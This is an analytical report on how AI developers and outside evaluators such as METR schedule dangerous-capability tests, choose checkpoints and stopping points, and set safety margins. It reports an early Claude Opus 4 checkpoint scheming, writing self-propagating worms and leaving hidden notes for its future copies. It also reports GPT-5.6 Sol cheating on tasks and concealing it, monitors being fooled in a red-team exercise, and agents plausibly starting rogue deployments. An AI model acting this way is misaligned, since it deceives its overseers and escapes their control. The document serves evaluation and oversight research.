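Several of the standard's criteria concern what a developer decided before testing. The developer should say which scores would be strong evidence for or against a dangerous ability, and whether it chose them before or after running the test. It should also say what evidence would have changed its conclusion, and whether it had registered that interpretation publicly or with a credible third party. In one of the standard's model answers, an imaginary developer registers in advance that a score below 60%, the level of a science undergraduate, on a laboratory troubleshooting test would be strong evidence against expert-level ability. A higher score would lead to more testing. The developer may revise its interpretation later if it openly says so.

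Under McCaslin and colleagues' reporting standard, a developer can earn full credit by admitting that it chose its cut-off after seeing the scores. They believe that evaluators should choose first, but the standard grades only the reporting, and they warn that a report can comply even if the tests behind it are highly flawed. The pre-registration they describe fixes what a score will mean, but not when to test, which checkpoint to use or when to stop, so a developer that registers a cut-off of 60% can still end elicitation when the score is 58%.

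Steven Adler (2025), a former OpenAI employee, argues in *AI companies should be safety-testing the most capable versions of their models* that companies should give a model extra training (fine-tuning) in a dangerous task, such as designing a novel bioweapon, before testing it. Otherwise, he argues, they underestimate how capable somebody could make the model. Adler found that only OpenAI had committed to this, and he could not tell from its public reports whether it was doing it. One commenter, whose team had helped to start dangerous-capability testing in 2022, recalled warning that the tests would be "worse than useless" if fine-tuning never became an important part of them. A rule that companies test the most capable version would leave them less room to choose a version by its score, though Adler does not ask for a schedule.

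In April 2025, Adler proposed a "minimum testing period" for frontier AI in his newsletter, *Clear-Eyed AI*, so that companies would not fall behind their rivals by taking time over safety. A minimum would prevent testers from stopping at the earliest and most misleading points, but it would not by itself determine which checkpoint they test or how they use the time.

In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025) focus more on what happens after a test. They want evaluators to state whether they will repeat it, when or under what conditions, and what would make the result obsolete, such as substantial further training. An evaluator that commits to these conditions when it publishes a score cannot later decide whether to retest based on convenience.

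OpenAI accepts advance commitment only for controlled comparisons between models. For these, it recommends keeping the tasks, scoring and budget fixed, and using either one shared harness or a set of standard harnesses chosen up front. For a claim about the most a model can do, it recommends the strongest credible set-up. It asks evaluators to report that set-up in detail but doesn't ask them to fix it beforehand.

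*NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (Vishwarupe, Flechais and colleagues, 2026) argues that in AI safety the claims with the largest consequences are often the hardest to reproduce. It proposes that NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, require researchers to list every safety claim in a paper, with the materials needed to check it and any uncertainty that comes from changes between checkpoints or from elicitation choices. If publishing the materials would be dangerous, a confidential panel or approved auditors could examine them. If even that is impossible, researchers could mention the claim as context but could not use it to argue that a model is below a threshold.

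This proposal would apply only to conference papers, so a developer could avoid it by publishing only a system card. It also aims to let others repeat a test, but repeating a test does not reveal how many tests the developer ran before choosing that one. However, a confidential panel like the one it describes could hold plans that are too sensitive for a public registry.

### When the model changes during testing

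The most obvious objection to borrowing from medicine is that a drug stays the same throughout a trial, and the researchers already know how to administer it. A model goes through further training during testing, while testers are still learning how best to draw out its abilities. A commenter on Adler's essay pointed out that the most capable version of a model does not yet exist on release day, because users go on to build better harnesses for it. Adler largely agreed, though he added that companies sometimes have specialised versions in-house and do not appear to test those either. A developer that rigidly followed a plan written in January might spend March testing an outdated checkpoint with outdated methods, and get a score that was free of selection bias but much too low.

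Clinical researchers have a similar problem, since they often learn during a trial that they chose the wrong dose or enrolled too few patients. An adaptive design lets them change course under rules they wrote before the trial began. For example, they might plan to test three doses and drop the least effective one based on the data at the halfway point, or to enroll more patients if results vary more than expected. *Adaptive Designs for Clinical Trials* (2025) is a draft guideline from the International Council for Harmonisation (ICH), through which drug regulators and companies agree on common guidelines. The ICH endorsed the draft and opened it to public consultation.

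A plan for elicitation could work in the same way. Suppose testers commit to testing for at least 28 days, and for at least 14 days after discovering any method that raises the best score by 0.05 or more. The best score stays at 0.60 from day 14 until day 25, when someone gives the model a better tool and the score rises to 0.70. A fixed 28-day limit would end testing three days later, when the testers had hardly begun to use the tool. Under the adaptive rule, testing continues until at least day 39. The testers can use a method that nobody had thought of at the start, but they don't get to decide whether it justifies more time. The rule can only lengthen testing, so a run of reassuring scores can't end it early.

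Later checkpoints also need a rule. The developer could commit to repeating certain tests after a stated amount of further training, or if a new checkpoint improves by more than a stated amount on a quick benchmark.

The FDA's distinction between exploratory and confirmatory trials addresses another part of the objection. Researchers may change the design of an exploratory trial as results come in, but to formally prove that a drug works they need a confirmatory trial, with hypotheses stated in advance. Testers could likewise explore freely, then freeze the best set-up they have found and run it on the release candidate with new questions. Alarming exploratory results would still count, but a claim that the model is below a threshold would have to rest on the tests the developer had planned in advance.

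The reply has limits, because an adaptive plan makes the result harder to steer but does not come with a known error rate. Statisticians can calculate how often many adaptive trials will produce a false positive, because they know how chance behaves when patients receive treatments at random, but nobody can calculate how often a search with a 14-day extension will miss a dangerous ability, since that depends on ideas the testers have not had. Some discoveries will also fall outside any rule written in advance, and the developer will have to amend the plan during testing. This gives it back some discretion, though readers can see from a dated amendment what it changed and which scores it already had.

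A plan also does not ensure that the tests are good. A developer could register a week of weak elicitation on an easy set of questions and carry it out exactly as written. To prevent this, someone with the expertise to recognise a poor plan would have to review it before testing starts.

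## The case for leaving the choices to the developer

Developers who want to keep control of the date, the checkpoint and the stopping point argue that the purpose of a dangerous-capability test is to decide whether a model can be released. The company needs to show either that the model is safely below the threshold or that the safeguards the threshold demands are already in place, and it can do this without an exact score. Similarly, an engineer who certifies a bridge for ten-tonne lorries has to show that it will carry more than ten tonnes, but she doesn't need to know whether it would collapse at 40 or at 45. On this view, testing an early checkpoint or ending elicitation after two weeks does no harm if a later checkpoint or two more weeks would have led to the same decision.

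An OpenAI employee who posts as Roon made this argument in December 2024, when people complained that some scores in the system card for the o1 model came from an earlier, weaker checkpoint. In a reply quoted in thezvi's *The o1 System Card Is Not About o1*, he wrote that the tests are "more intended to certify that models are not dangerous" than to showcase what they can do. He added that OpenAI had not redone the work because progress was so fast that it now had to write more of these cards.

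thezvi objected that OpenAI's own card called its results a lower bound on the risk, while anyone deciding whether a model is safe needs an upper bound. The bridge shows why this matters. When a bridge holds a test load, the engineer knows that it is at least that strong, so any error is on the safe side. When a model reaches a certain score, the tester knows that it is at least that dangerous, and the error is on the other side. A developer can do without an exact score, but it has to add something to the score it has, to allow for ability the test missed.

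### Practical reasons

Some tests take too long to start only once the final checkpoint is ready. Anthropic first gave its staff an early version of Claude Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026 and published the system card six weeks later, on 7 April. Its biology tests included sessions in which specialists compared the model's help with that of human experts, and a trial in which biology PhD graduates tried to construct catastrophic scenarios with the model. Anthropic ran these tests on a helpful-only version of an earlier snapshot. A rule that only the final checkpoint counts would have forced Anthropic to hold back the finished model for weeks or cut the human work short.

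Many models also fall well short of the frontier. According to the Frontier Model Forum, a developer may exempt models trained with less than a set amount of compute from these assessments, unless they have a worrying speciality, such as training mainly on biological sequences. OpenAI ordinarily requires no extra safety measures when it fine-tunes or compresses a model already found to be below its High threshold. If every such model needed the full set of tests, specialists would have less time for the strongest ones. But the Forum counts the early screening as sufficient evidence of lower risk, so if the screening underestimates a model, nobody runs the longer test that would have revealed the mistake.

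A schedule tied to large training runs could also miss changes. OpenAI says it can now improve models more often, sometimes without a major new run, so it relies on automated tests that can keep up with frequent releases. It has experts check periodically that those tests still measure the right things.

Evaluation methods improve during testing. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic studied the model's failures and rewrote its prompts to address them. The Frontier Model Forum notes that evaluators often discover the limits of an experiment only while running it, and concludes that pre-registration "may sometimes be undesirable". An adaptive plan would address much of that objection. Late in its testing, Anthropic also found oversights that could have led it to underestimate the model. The team needed the freedom to correct them, but it could not have known how far off its scores might be until it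 found them.

Longer testing would add to the expense and delay that developers already face from safety measures. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes how the company tightened security after its models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The work brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". OpenAI paused one kind of training on its latest models for two weeks and kept its largest planned run on hold. It estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the cost of the computing it monitors. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI acknowledged that stricter requirements were slowing its releases. Most of this expense and delay came from security and monitoring rather than from capability tests. Delay can also hurt people outside the company. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to organisations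 that maintain important software so that they could find and repair flaws, and they could not start until they had the model.

The same costs are a reason to distrust the developer's discretion, since the company that pays for a delay also decides how much testing is enough. Developers can answer that they sometimes choose to wait. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns, as industry faces new safety pressures* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September after its own researchers raised concerns. The company's head of safety systems said the model "didn't quite meet the bar". The concerns were about unauthorised behaviour rather than dangerous ability, so the case shows that a developer will act on a bad result but is little evidence of how hard one will look for dangerous ability.

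### Reporting the highest score

Anthropic has a safeguard against choosing a checkpoint for its low score. For Mythos Preview, it ran its automated chemical and biological tests on several snapshots and a helpful-only version, then reported the highest score on each test to estimate the upper limit of the model's ability. The highest scores may come from different versions, so together they may somewhat overstate the ability of any single version.

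This rule removes the advantage of testing many checkpoints. In the earlier example of five equally able checkpoints, it turns an average understatement of 0.035 into an overstatement of the same size, which errs on the side of caution. It also prevents a checkpoint that refuses to answer from lowering the reported score, as long as another one answers.

The rule of reporting the highest score does much less to address the choice of stopping point. Suppose the team stops elicitation on all five checkpoints at day 28 of the earlier search, when the best score is 0.22 below what the model can eventually reach. Taking the highest of the five scores recovers only about 0.035 of that gap. The rule also covers only the checkpoints the developer chose to test. If the developer leaves out the last one, and the training just before it added ability, the highest score among the others will still be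 too low. Readers would need a list of all the checkpoints and their dates to notice the omission.

The rule doesn't cover the slower human tests, because Anthropic ran them on a single earlier snapshot. It chose that snapshot using automated tests and what its staff knew about the differences between versions, and automated comparisons then made it confident that the snapshot's dangerous abilities were comparable to the final model's. But Anthropic also reports that Mythos Preview scores near the top of many of its most concrete tests. Two snapshots that both score near the top of a test will look alike even if one is much better at the long, open-ended work the specialists were judging. Automated tests therefore become less able to show that two snapshots are equivalent as models get stronger.

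Mythos Preview did worse than two older and generally weaker models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6, on a test of evading the checks that companies make before they synthesise DNA. It may be worse at this task, or the testers may not have found the right way to prompt it. The rule of taking the highest score also can't show which of these explanations is right.

### When developers' own policies call for tests

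Anthropic once set fixed intervals for its tests. Under its first Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, it would test after every fourfold increase in effective compute, a measure that combines the computing used in training with improvements in training methods, and every three months, to catch gains from fine-tuning and better tools. The second version, in October 2024, kept the fourfold trigger but lengthened the three-month interval to six months' worth of such gains. Anthropic said that a three-month cycle would have pushed its teams to test often rather than thoroughly. Neither version specified when elicitation had to stop.

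Version 3, which Anthropic adopted in February 2026, puts more weight on regular risk reports that cover all its models. If the company releases a model "significantly more capable" than those in the last report, it must "publish a discussion" of how the new model changes the analysis. The trigger is a release rather than a multiple of compute, and Anthropic judges what counts as significant. The company must still address whether a model has crossed each threshold, but it now puts less emphasis on whether a given test can "rule out" a dangerous ability and more on its overall assessment of risk.

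In the first version of its Frontier Safety Framework, in May 2024, Google DeepMind also aimed to test at set intervals, after every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. It planned to set the alarm level of its "early warning" tests low enough to leave a buffer, in case a model reached a threshold before the next round. The February 2025 version replaced the intervals with an intention to test the most powerful models regularly, and more often if the buffer no longer seemed adequate. The buffer has to be at least as large as the gain a model can make between two rounds, so outsiders can't check whether it is big enough without a stated interval.

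OpenAI ties its tests to deployment. Its Preparedness Framework applies to any new or updated deployment with a "plausible chance of reaching a capability threshold" that existing safeguards do not address. This includes important agents that only its own staff will use. The main timing rule reads: "Prior to deployment, every covered model undergoes the suite of Scalable Evaluations", which are the automated tests. If its forecasts suggest that a model could pose a severe risk during development, OpenAI promises to "select an appropriate checkpoint during development", but it does not say how it will choose. It does set in advance the score on each automated test that will count as a sign that the model may have reached a threshold.

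These rules are changing. OpenAI (2026) wrote in May that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach, but in August it announced that it would revise the framework to cover training as well as deployment. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. By November, a model had to pass one safety review before moving from research to internal use and another before public release, according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表* (日本時事新聞, 2026). OpenAI has thus accepted that some checks must come at fixed points in a model's life, but it still chooses the checkpoint and decides when elicitation ends.

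### How large a safety margin has to be

The certification argument depends on a margin between the reported score and the threshold. Suppose the threshold is again 0.80 and the developer declares a model safe only if it scores 0.80 − m or less, where m is the margin. Let b be the shortfall, the amount by which the test understates what a model can do with serious effort, and assume for simplicity that it is the same for every model. The strongest model that can pass then has a true ability of 0.80 − m + b, which is at or below the threshold only if the margin is at least as large as the shortfall.

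The table gives the ability of the strongest model that passes, using three shortfalls from the earlier examples.

| Margin | Highest passing score | Lowest of five checkpoints (shortfall 0.035) | Search ends on day 42 (shortfall 0.11) | Search ends on day 28 (shortfall 0.22) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.75 | 0.785 | 0.86 | 0.97 |
| 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.735 | 0.81 | 0.92 |
| 0.25 | 0.55 | 0.585 | 0.66 | 0.77 |

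A margin of 0.05 covers the average effect of picking the lowest of five checkpoints, but it is far too small if the search ends on day 28. Luck adds somewhat to the problem. If a model's true ability is exactly 0.80, a single checkpoint still passes with that margin about 5% of the time, and the lowest of five passes about 22% of the time. The highest of five almost never passes, which is a point in favour of Anthropic's rule.

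A developer could choose a margin of 0.25 and be safe in all three cases, but this would cause more false alarms. Even if its tests were good, with a shortfall of only 0.035, it would have to treat a model with a true ability of 0.60 as possibly dangerous. Developers therefore have their own reason to fix some choices in advance, since a smaller shortfall justifies a narrower margin.

The developer also has to make the size of the margin public and set it before seeing the score. Otherwise, a team that gets 0.68 can decide that 0.10 is enough. The Frontier Model Forum recommends safety margins where evidence is thin, and OpenAI promises to allow for undiscovered ability in its assessments, but neither gives a figure. A figure may not be possible for some of the evidence. Many of Anthropic's automated tests are saturated, so it relies more on trends across models and on reports from its own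 staff, and nobody knows how to apply a numerical margin to a staff member's opinion.

These choices matter little for a model far below the threshold. If the model scores 0.40, the test would have to miss more than 0.40 of its ability to give the wrong answer. In the earlier example, that would take something as careless as stopping after a week. At 0.70, missing a little over 0.10 is enough. The Frontier Model Forum similarly warns, about its quickest tests, that near a threshold even small gains on a benchmark "could correspond to meaningful progress". The certification argument was therefore strongest when models were less capable, and it is harder to make now that OpenAI has placed GPT-6 Astra at its highest cyber threshold.

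Developers can then rely on the other half of their argument, that the necessary safeguards are already in place. Anthropic found it hard to be confident whether Mythos Preview could significantly help people with basic training make known biological or chemical weapons, and applied strong protections anyway. It calls the question of whether a model has crossed a threshold "less load-bearing" in such cases. This is right, because a biased ability score can't change a decision that doesn't depend on it. But the decision now depends on tests of the safeguards, which can be biased in the same way. It also depends on the model staying below the next threshold, which covers novel weapons far more destructive than known ones. Anthropic judged that Mythos Preview was below that threshold, citing its weaknesses in open-ended scientific reasoning and strategic judgment. That conclusion relied heavily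 on the specialists' work with the earlier snapshot, which the highest-score rule does not cover.

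## The case for outside reviews on a calendar

METR and some others would have an outside body assess AI companies on dates set in advance, whereas the debate so far has been about how to test a model that a developer is about to release. The outside body would examine whatever models a company has on those dates, whether or not it plans to release them, along with internal evidence such as incident records and the results of the company's own monitoring.

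Suppose a company agrees in January to reviews on 1 March and 1 September. It can't move the March review forward to finish it before a large training run. It can't choose the checkpoint either, because the reviewers look at every model in use that day. In the earlier example of five equally able checkpoints, a developer gained by reporting only the lowest score, but here the reviewers could ask for the other four scores. The company could still keep a strong new model out of use until 2 March, but its staff would have to do without it until then, and the reviewers would see it in September.

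When outside reviews follow a calendar, reviewers must still decide when to stop looking for dangerous abilities, and they usually know the model less well than its developers.

### What a test before release leaves out

In January 2025, METR argued that testing before deployment "is not an adequate framework for AI risk management". One reason is that companies use models internally before releasing them, and never release some of them at all. According to thezvi, the internal-only model in Anthropic's August 2026 report scored 62.8% on a test of whether a model could substitute for the company's researchers, while Mythos 5 scored 50.3%. If assessment had waited for a release, people outside the company would not have heard of the stronger model.

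Some risks also depend more on the company than on the model. For three weeks in early 2026, a METR researcher worked inside Anthropic, playing the part of a misbehaving AI agent to test whether the monitoring software would catch the misbehavior. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the researcher disabled or fooled the monitors with modest effort, but they would have raised the alarm almost immediately if they had also covered the researcher's notes, the equivalent of a model's written reasoning. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters meant to stop Anthropic's models from helping with biological weapons were off for contractors for 11 months, until April 2026. Anthropic disclosed this in its August risk report. A test of the model's abilities could not have revealed it, because the fault was in how the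 company had set up its systems.

When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the model cheated on tasks and sometimes concealed its misbehaviour. METR found this somewhat reassuring because it suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. But if a later model seemed to misbehave much less, it might have become more honest or learned to avoid detection, and more tests of the same kind would not show which. METR calls this "impossible to validate in a traditional pre-deployment evaluation paradigm". To find out, evaluators would need to know how the company trained the model and what its monitors had detected.

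These arguments are most persuasive for risks that arise inside the company, such as agents escaping control or AI speeding up AI research, and less persuasive for misuse by the public. If a model can guide a novice through making a pathogen, most people who might exploit that get access on release day, so a review three months later comes too late. Calendar reviews therefore can't replace pre-release tests of biological and cyber abilities.

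### METR's first Frontier Risk Report

METR tried the approach in February and March 2026 with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and published its first Frontier Risk Report on 19 May. The companies gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the models' written reasoning, and to non-public information, such as how staff used the models. A developer has much less discretion in choosing its most capable model than in choosing a representative checkpoint, provided it tells the reviewers about every model it has.

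METR ran six benchmarks and set the models eight open-ended challenges, including hacking METR's infrastructure. It concluded that agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It also concluded that they could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept it running against a determined effort to shut it down. METR says its access let it set this limit on the risk without the caveats its earlier projects needed.

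According to Neal & Leroy, the law firm that advised METR, each company received a private report, and a public report of more than 300 pages summarises the findings across all four companies. The companies could decide which non-public evidence METR disclosed but "had no editorial control", according to a METR post reproduced in Backlist's *METR's first Frontier Risk Report*.

A company could also leave the exercise without any public disclosure. This limits what readers can infer about the industry, though it does not cast doubt on what METR found at the four companies that stayed. Suppose ten companies join such an exercise, and three have monitoring that agents can easily evade. If two of those three leave quietly, the public report covers eight companies, one of which has the problem, so readers see a failure rate of 12.5% instead of 30%. Developers on Chatbot Arena had the same advantage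 when they could withdraw private variants that scored badly.

The option to withdraw may matter even if no company uses it. A company that can leave has some bargaining power over the reviewers, who would lose their access and part of their report if it did. But companies might have refused to join a first trial without that option. A reasonable compromise would be to publish the list of participants before work begins, as trial registries do. Companies could still leave, but readers would know which ones had.

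### Anthropic's periodic risk reports

Anthropic publishes its own risk reports every three to six months under its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026). Each report describes the situation on a stated coverage date, no more than 30 days before publication, and includes every model the public can use on that date. It also includes internal models that Anthropic believes could pose significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research than the models in earlier reports. Any model that Anthropic uses for large-scale, fully autonomous research automatically meets this standard.

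Anthropic's February *Risk Report* (2026) was the first under this policy. Unlike a system card, it assesses the company's activities as a whole, including its safeguards and security. The second report has a coverage date of 15 July and came out on 14 August, the longest delay the policy allows. In it, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low".

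System cards update the risk assessment between reports. The card for Mythos 5.1, for example, refers readers to the August report for why Anthropic had become less certain about misalignment, and then adds the new model's test results. Alongside its rule about significantly more capable releases, the policy has a similar rule for internal models, which release-based reporting would miss. Anthropic must publish an analysis within 30 days of deciding that an internal model poses significantly greater risks than any model it has already analysed in public.

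A range of three to six months still leaves Anthropic some choice of publication date. Suppose a strong model goes into internal use the day after a report's coverage date. That report, published a month later, can omit the model, and the next may not appear for another six months, so outsiders could wait seven months to read about it. The 30-day rule would shorten the wait, but only once Anthropic had judged that the model posed significantly greater risks. A fixed publication date would remove the choice and add little burden.

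Anthropic also writes these reports itself. Its policy requires an outside review only when a model has crossed the threshold for automated AI research and the company has removed so much from the public version that readers can't judge the conclusions. Anthropic decides whether a model has crossed the threshold. Its leaders, its board or its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, can decide whether too much has been removed. The trust can also request a review in other cases. It had not requested one for the August report, and thezvi criticised that omission, but METR reviewed parts of the report anyway.

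### The second exercise and METR's proposal

METR's second exercise ran from August to October 2026, and its main published results concern Anthropic. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had begun giving a METR team "employee-like access". It said it could not publish everything relevant to safety because some of the information would help attackers or competitors, so it wanted outsiders to see that information and publish their conclusions.

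The access mattered because the private version of Anthropic's August report was less definite than the public one, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, its central estimate was just below 2, and although Anthropic thought this more likely too high than too low, it considered a true figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated that one of the company's leading indicators implied 1.97. The difference between 1.97 and 2 means very little with a measure this uncertain, but a reader of the public version could easily have thought the company was well short of doubling its research speed.

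In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought those models had plausibly already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold. When METR then assessed the position in October, most of the METR staff involved judged that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before. ABC News reported in *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) that the comparison was with the previous year.

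METR had disagreed with Anthropic before. In May, METR (2026) found that the February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, and it expected the company to revise the public version. METR accepts no payment for its evaluations, but developers give it free access and computing, which it also uses for research. This dependence is a fair concern, though it has not stopped METR from contradicting a company that gives it access.

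METR now proposes that developers work with it on three analyses. The first would examine the incidents a company has recorded internally to assess whether its training might be hiding evidence of worse misalignment. The second would assess whether the company's internal agents could do serious harm undetected. The third would measure how much automation is speeding up improvements in its models' abilities. Developers could not answer any of these questions from a single checkpoint's score. The proposal does not cover biological weapons, for which Anthropic is working with SecureBio, another outside evaluator.

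### What companies can keep out of a review

Companies that open their records to outsiders usually keep some control over what the outsiders publish. The terms have varied considerably within one year.

| METR publication in 2026 | What the company could do | What METR reported |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier Risk Report, May | Decide which non-public evidence METR could disclose | The companies had no editorial control |
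| GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation, June | Review and approve the whole post | No change to conclusions, takeaways or tone |
| Review of Anthropic's section on misalignment, October | Veto publication or redact any part | No redactions and no changed conclusions |
| Assessment of Anthropic's research pace, November | Redact non-public information | Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative |

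When METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol, its informal understanding was that OpenAI was checking for confidential information, not approving conclusions about safety. But METR acknowledged that OpenAI had the legal right to block any conclusion about risk that relied on non-public information, and told readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight or accountability".

METR's statement that its conclusions did not change is good evidence about that one evaluation but weak evidence about evaluations in general, because a company with a veto can prevent a damaging review from being published. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under such a veto and reported that Anthropic had not used it. If Anthropic had blocked the review, readers might have had no reason to suspect that anything was missing.

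The November terms are better in this respect. They allowed METR to state in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) that Anthropic had redacted material and whether the findings depended on it. METR was also free to share its highest-level conclusions about risk, and it listed the important evidence that it could and could not discuss. Readers can see where evidence is missing, but they can't check it. METR also noted that much of the redacted evidence was open to more than one interpretation, so another evaluator might have reached a different verdict.

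Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, considers talk of "auditing" premature for a related reason. An auditor checks claims against accepted standards, but companies do not yet make structured claims about losing control of AI, and nobody has settled how to measure that risk. She argues that the field can't develop standards while it has to rely on opaque judgment. The November assessment fits her description fairly well, since the public has METR's verdict but little of the evidence behind it. Anthropic said it made the redactions because the information could speed up other developers, which is a real danger if AI is advancing too fast. A company could reduce this conflict by giving the same evidence confidentially to two or three evaluators and having each publish its own verdict. The public still could not check the evidence, but it would learn whether experts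 who had seen it agreed.

Wider access also creates a security risk. METR disclosed that attackers had stolen one of its keys for public models earlier in 2026 and later probed its infrastructure. METR believes the attackers reached no sensitive information, but an evaluator with employee-like access to several developers would be a more valuable target.

### Changes between reviews

Even a thorough review may be out of date by the time it is published. On 5 November, METR published its verdict on Anthropic's models as of 15 July, 113 days earlier. In the meantime, it had evaluated a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5. thezvi thought even the month between the coverage date and the August report was too long. He wrote that it would have seemed fine a year earlier, but "now it seems like quite a while".

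More frequent reviews would help, but each one takes up the time of scarce specialists. Anthropic's combination of periodic reports and updates for important new models is a sensible compromise, though it relies on the company to recognise which models are important. Reviewers could also state how long they expect a conclusion to last. METR came close in its first report, which warned that sturdier rogue deployments would become substantially more plausible in the coming months. If METR had also set an expiry date for its reassurance, a company that put off the next review would have been left without a current reassurance.

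## Is the checkpoint tested as capable as the model released?

A pre-release test can go out of date before the model launches, because training often continues after the test. A developer that relies on tests of an earlier checkpoint is assuming that the later training added little dangerous ability. People who want the checkpoint fixed in advance doubt this, or at least don't want to take the developer's word for it.

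The assumption matters most when an early checkpoint fails at a dangerous task, because the released model may have learned how to do it in the meantime. If the early checkpoint succeeds, the released model can probably do the task too, unless later training removed the ability. Testing an early checkpoint is therefore much more useful for detecting a danger than for ruling one out.

### OpenAI's o1

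OpenAI released o1, a model trained to reason at length before it answers, on 5 December 2024. Readers of the system card noticed that o1 often scored below o1-preview, the weaker version OpenAI had released earlier, and one analyst asked what the company had done to make the model worse. Roon, an OpenAI employee, replied that the dangerous-capability tests had used an earlier checkpoint "that does not follow instructions as well", and that the released o1 was better than o1-preview in every meaningful way.

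A model that answers in the wrong format can lose points on questions it got right, as Llama 4 Scout apparently did. Two checkpoints with the same knowledge can therefore get quite different scores.

thezvi, the pen name of Zvi Mowshowitz, had already drafted a review of the card when he found this out, and had to rewrite it. He objected that OpenAI had published the card alongside o1 and under o1's name without telling readers that many of the scores belonged to a weaker version. On 11 December he asked the company which parts described the released o1, or the more powerful o1 pro, and two days later he had no substantive answer. He assumed that OpenAI had run another round of dangerous-capability tests on the final models, but he could find no statement that it had.

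In a later, clearer edition of the card, OpenAI named two checkpoints, a near-final one and the release of 5 December. It had run its dangerous-capability tests on the near-final checkpoint, which outside testers also received, and most of its refusal tests on the release. OpenAI described the changes between the two as incremental improvements in following formats and instructions, and judged that the earlier results still applied. By this account, thezvi was wrong to think that the refusal tests missed the released model and to presume that METR had tested the final one. Developers should name the checkpoint next to each score, since even a careful reader can make these mistakes.

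OpenAI's reason for carrying the results over is hard to reconcile with Roon's explanation. He blamed the low scores on poor instruction following, but the card described better instruction following as a change too small to require new tests. They could both be right if the change was large enough to put o1 behind o1-preview on some tests but too small to alter its risk ratings, which were medium for biological and similar weapons and low for cyberattacks. Readers would have needed the released model's scores on at least a few of the same tests to check this.

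### An early Claude Opus 4

An early checkpoint of Claude Opus 4 appeared to behave worse than the released model. Apollo Research, which specialises in testing models for deception, examined the checkpoint before the model's release in May 2025. According to Anthropic's system card, the checkpoint schemed and deceived so often that Apollo advised against deploying it, either publicly or inside the company. When told to pursue a goal above all else, it tried to write self-propagating worms, fabricated legal documents and left hidden notes for later copies of itself. Apollo thought these attempts would probably have failed in practice.

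Anthropic attributed most of this to a fault it already knew about: the snapshot too readily obeyed harmful instructions from whoever had set it up. The company had accidentally left out training data meant to prevent this. It restored the data and reported that the final model showed such behaviour much less often.

Apollo was testing the model's inclinations, not its abilities. Developers usually spend the last part of training making a model more useful and better behaved, so tests of an early checkpoint tend to understate the released model's abilities and overstate its bad behavior. A rule against testing early checkpoints would have been a mistake here, because a warning is most useful while there is still time to change the model.

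Apollo's advice applied to a version that Anthropic did not release, so Anthropic was not simply overruling it. But in the card, Anthropic supported its claim of improvement with its own tests of later snapshots rather than a second round of testing by Apollo. Readers could not compare the two versions on the scenarios that had caused the alarm.

### Claude Mythos 5.1

In the September 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, Anthropic makes conflicting statements about which checkpoints it tested. The introduction states that scores come from the final snapshots unless the card specifies otherwise. The summary of the catastrophic risks section states that all the evaluations in that section were "run on the final snapshot". Two pages later, however, Anthropic describes biology and chemistry tests on several snapshots, including an earlier helpful-only one.

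The more detailed description is probably the accurate one, since it also explains why Anthropic used the earlier version. The final model tended to refuse in the expert sessions and in the automated tests about known weapons, so "several scores" on these tasks come from the earlier helpful-only snapshot. The text gives scores of 0.81 and 0.87 for two long virology tasks and 0.58 for the Virology Capabilities Test, but not which version produced each. The specialists also generally used an "earlier (but representative)" snapshot. Only the automated tests about novel weapons ran entirely on the final model.

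The difference between the version tested and the version released matters little for known weapons. Anthropic concluded that Mythos 5.1 may have crossed the threshold for known weapons and applied the corresponding protections. If an earlier version was capable enough to justify that conclusion, the final version very likely is too.

The threshold for novel weapons is the difficult case because Anthropic's conclusion there is reassuring. It judged that the model could not replace the rare experts such a project would need, largely because of weaknesses seen in the human sessions. The model seldom had new ideas, accepted weak plans until somebody challenged them, and occasionally misreported the findings of published studies and gave made-up figures without hedging. Most of the evidence for these weaknesses comes from people working with the earlier snapshot.

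Anthropic offers some support for the word "representative". It reports that similar weaknesses are "readily observed" in the final Mythos 5.1, and that the helpful-only version refused or underperformed on only a small fraction of tasks. It also says the weaknesses may be somewhat more pronounced in the version the experts used, which modestly reduces its confidence. Any error therefore probably makes the model look too weak. But Anthropic doesn't report scores for the earlier and final snapshots side by side, so readers can't tell how large the error might be. For Mythos Preview, it did at least say that automated comparisons supported its choice of snapshot.

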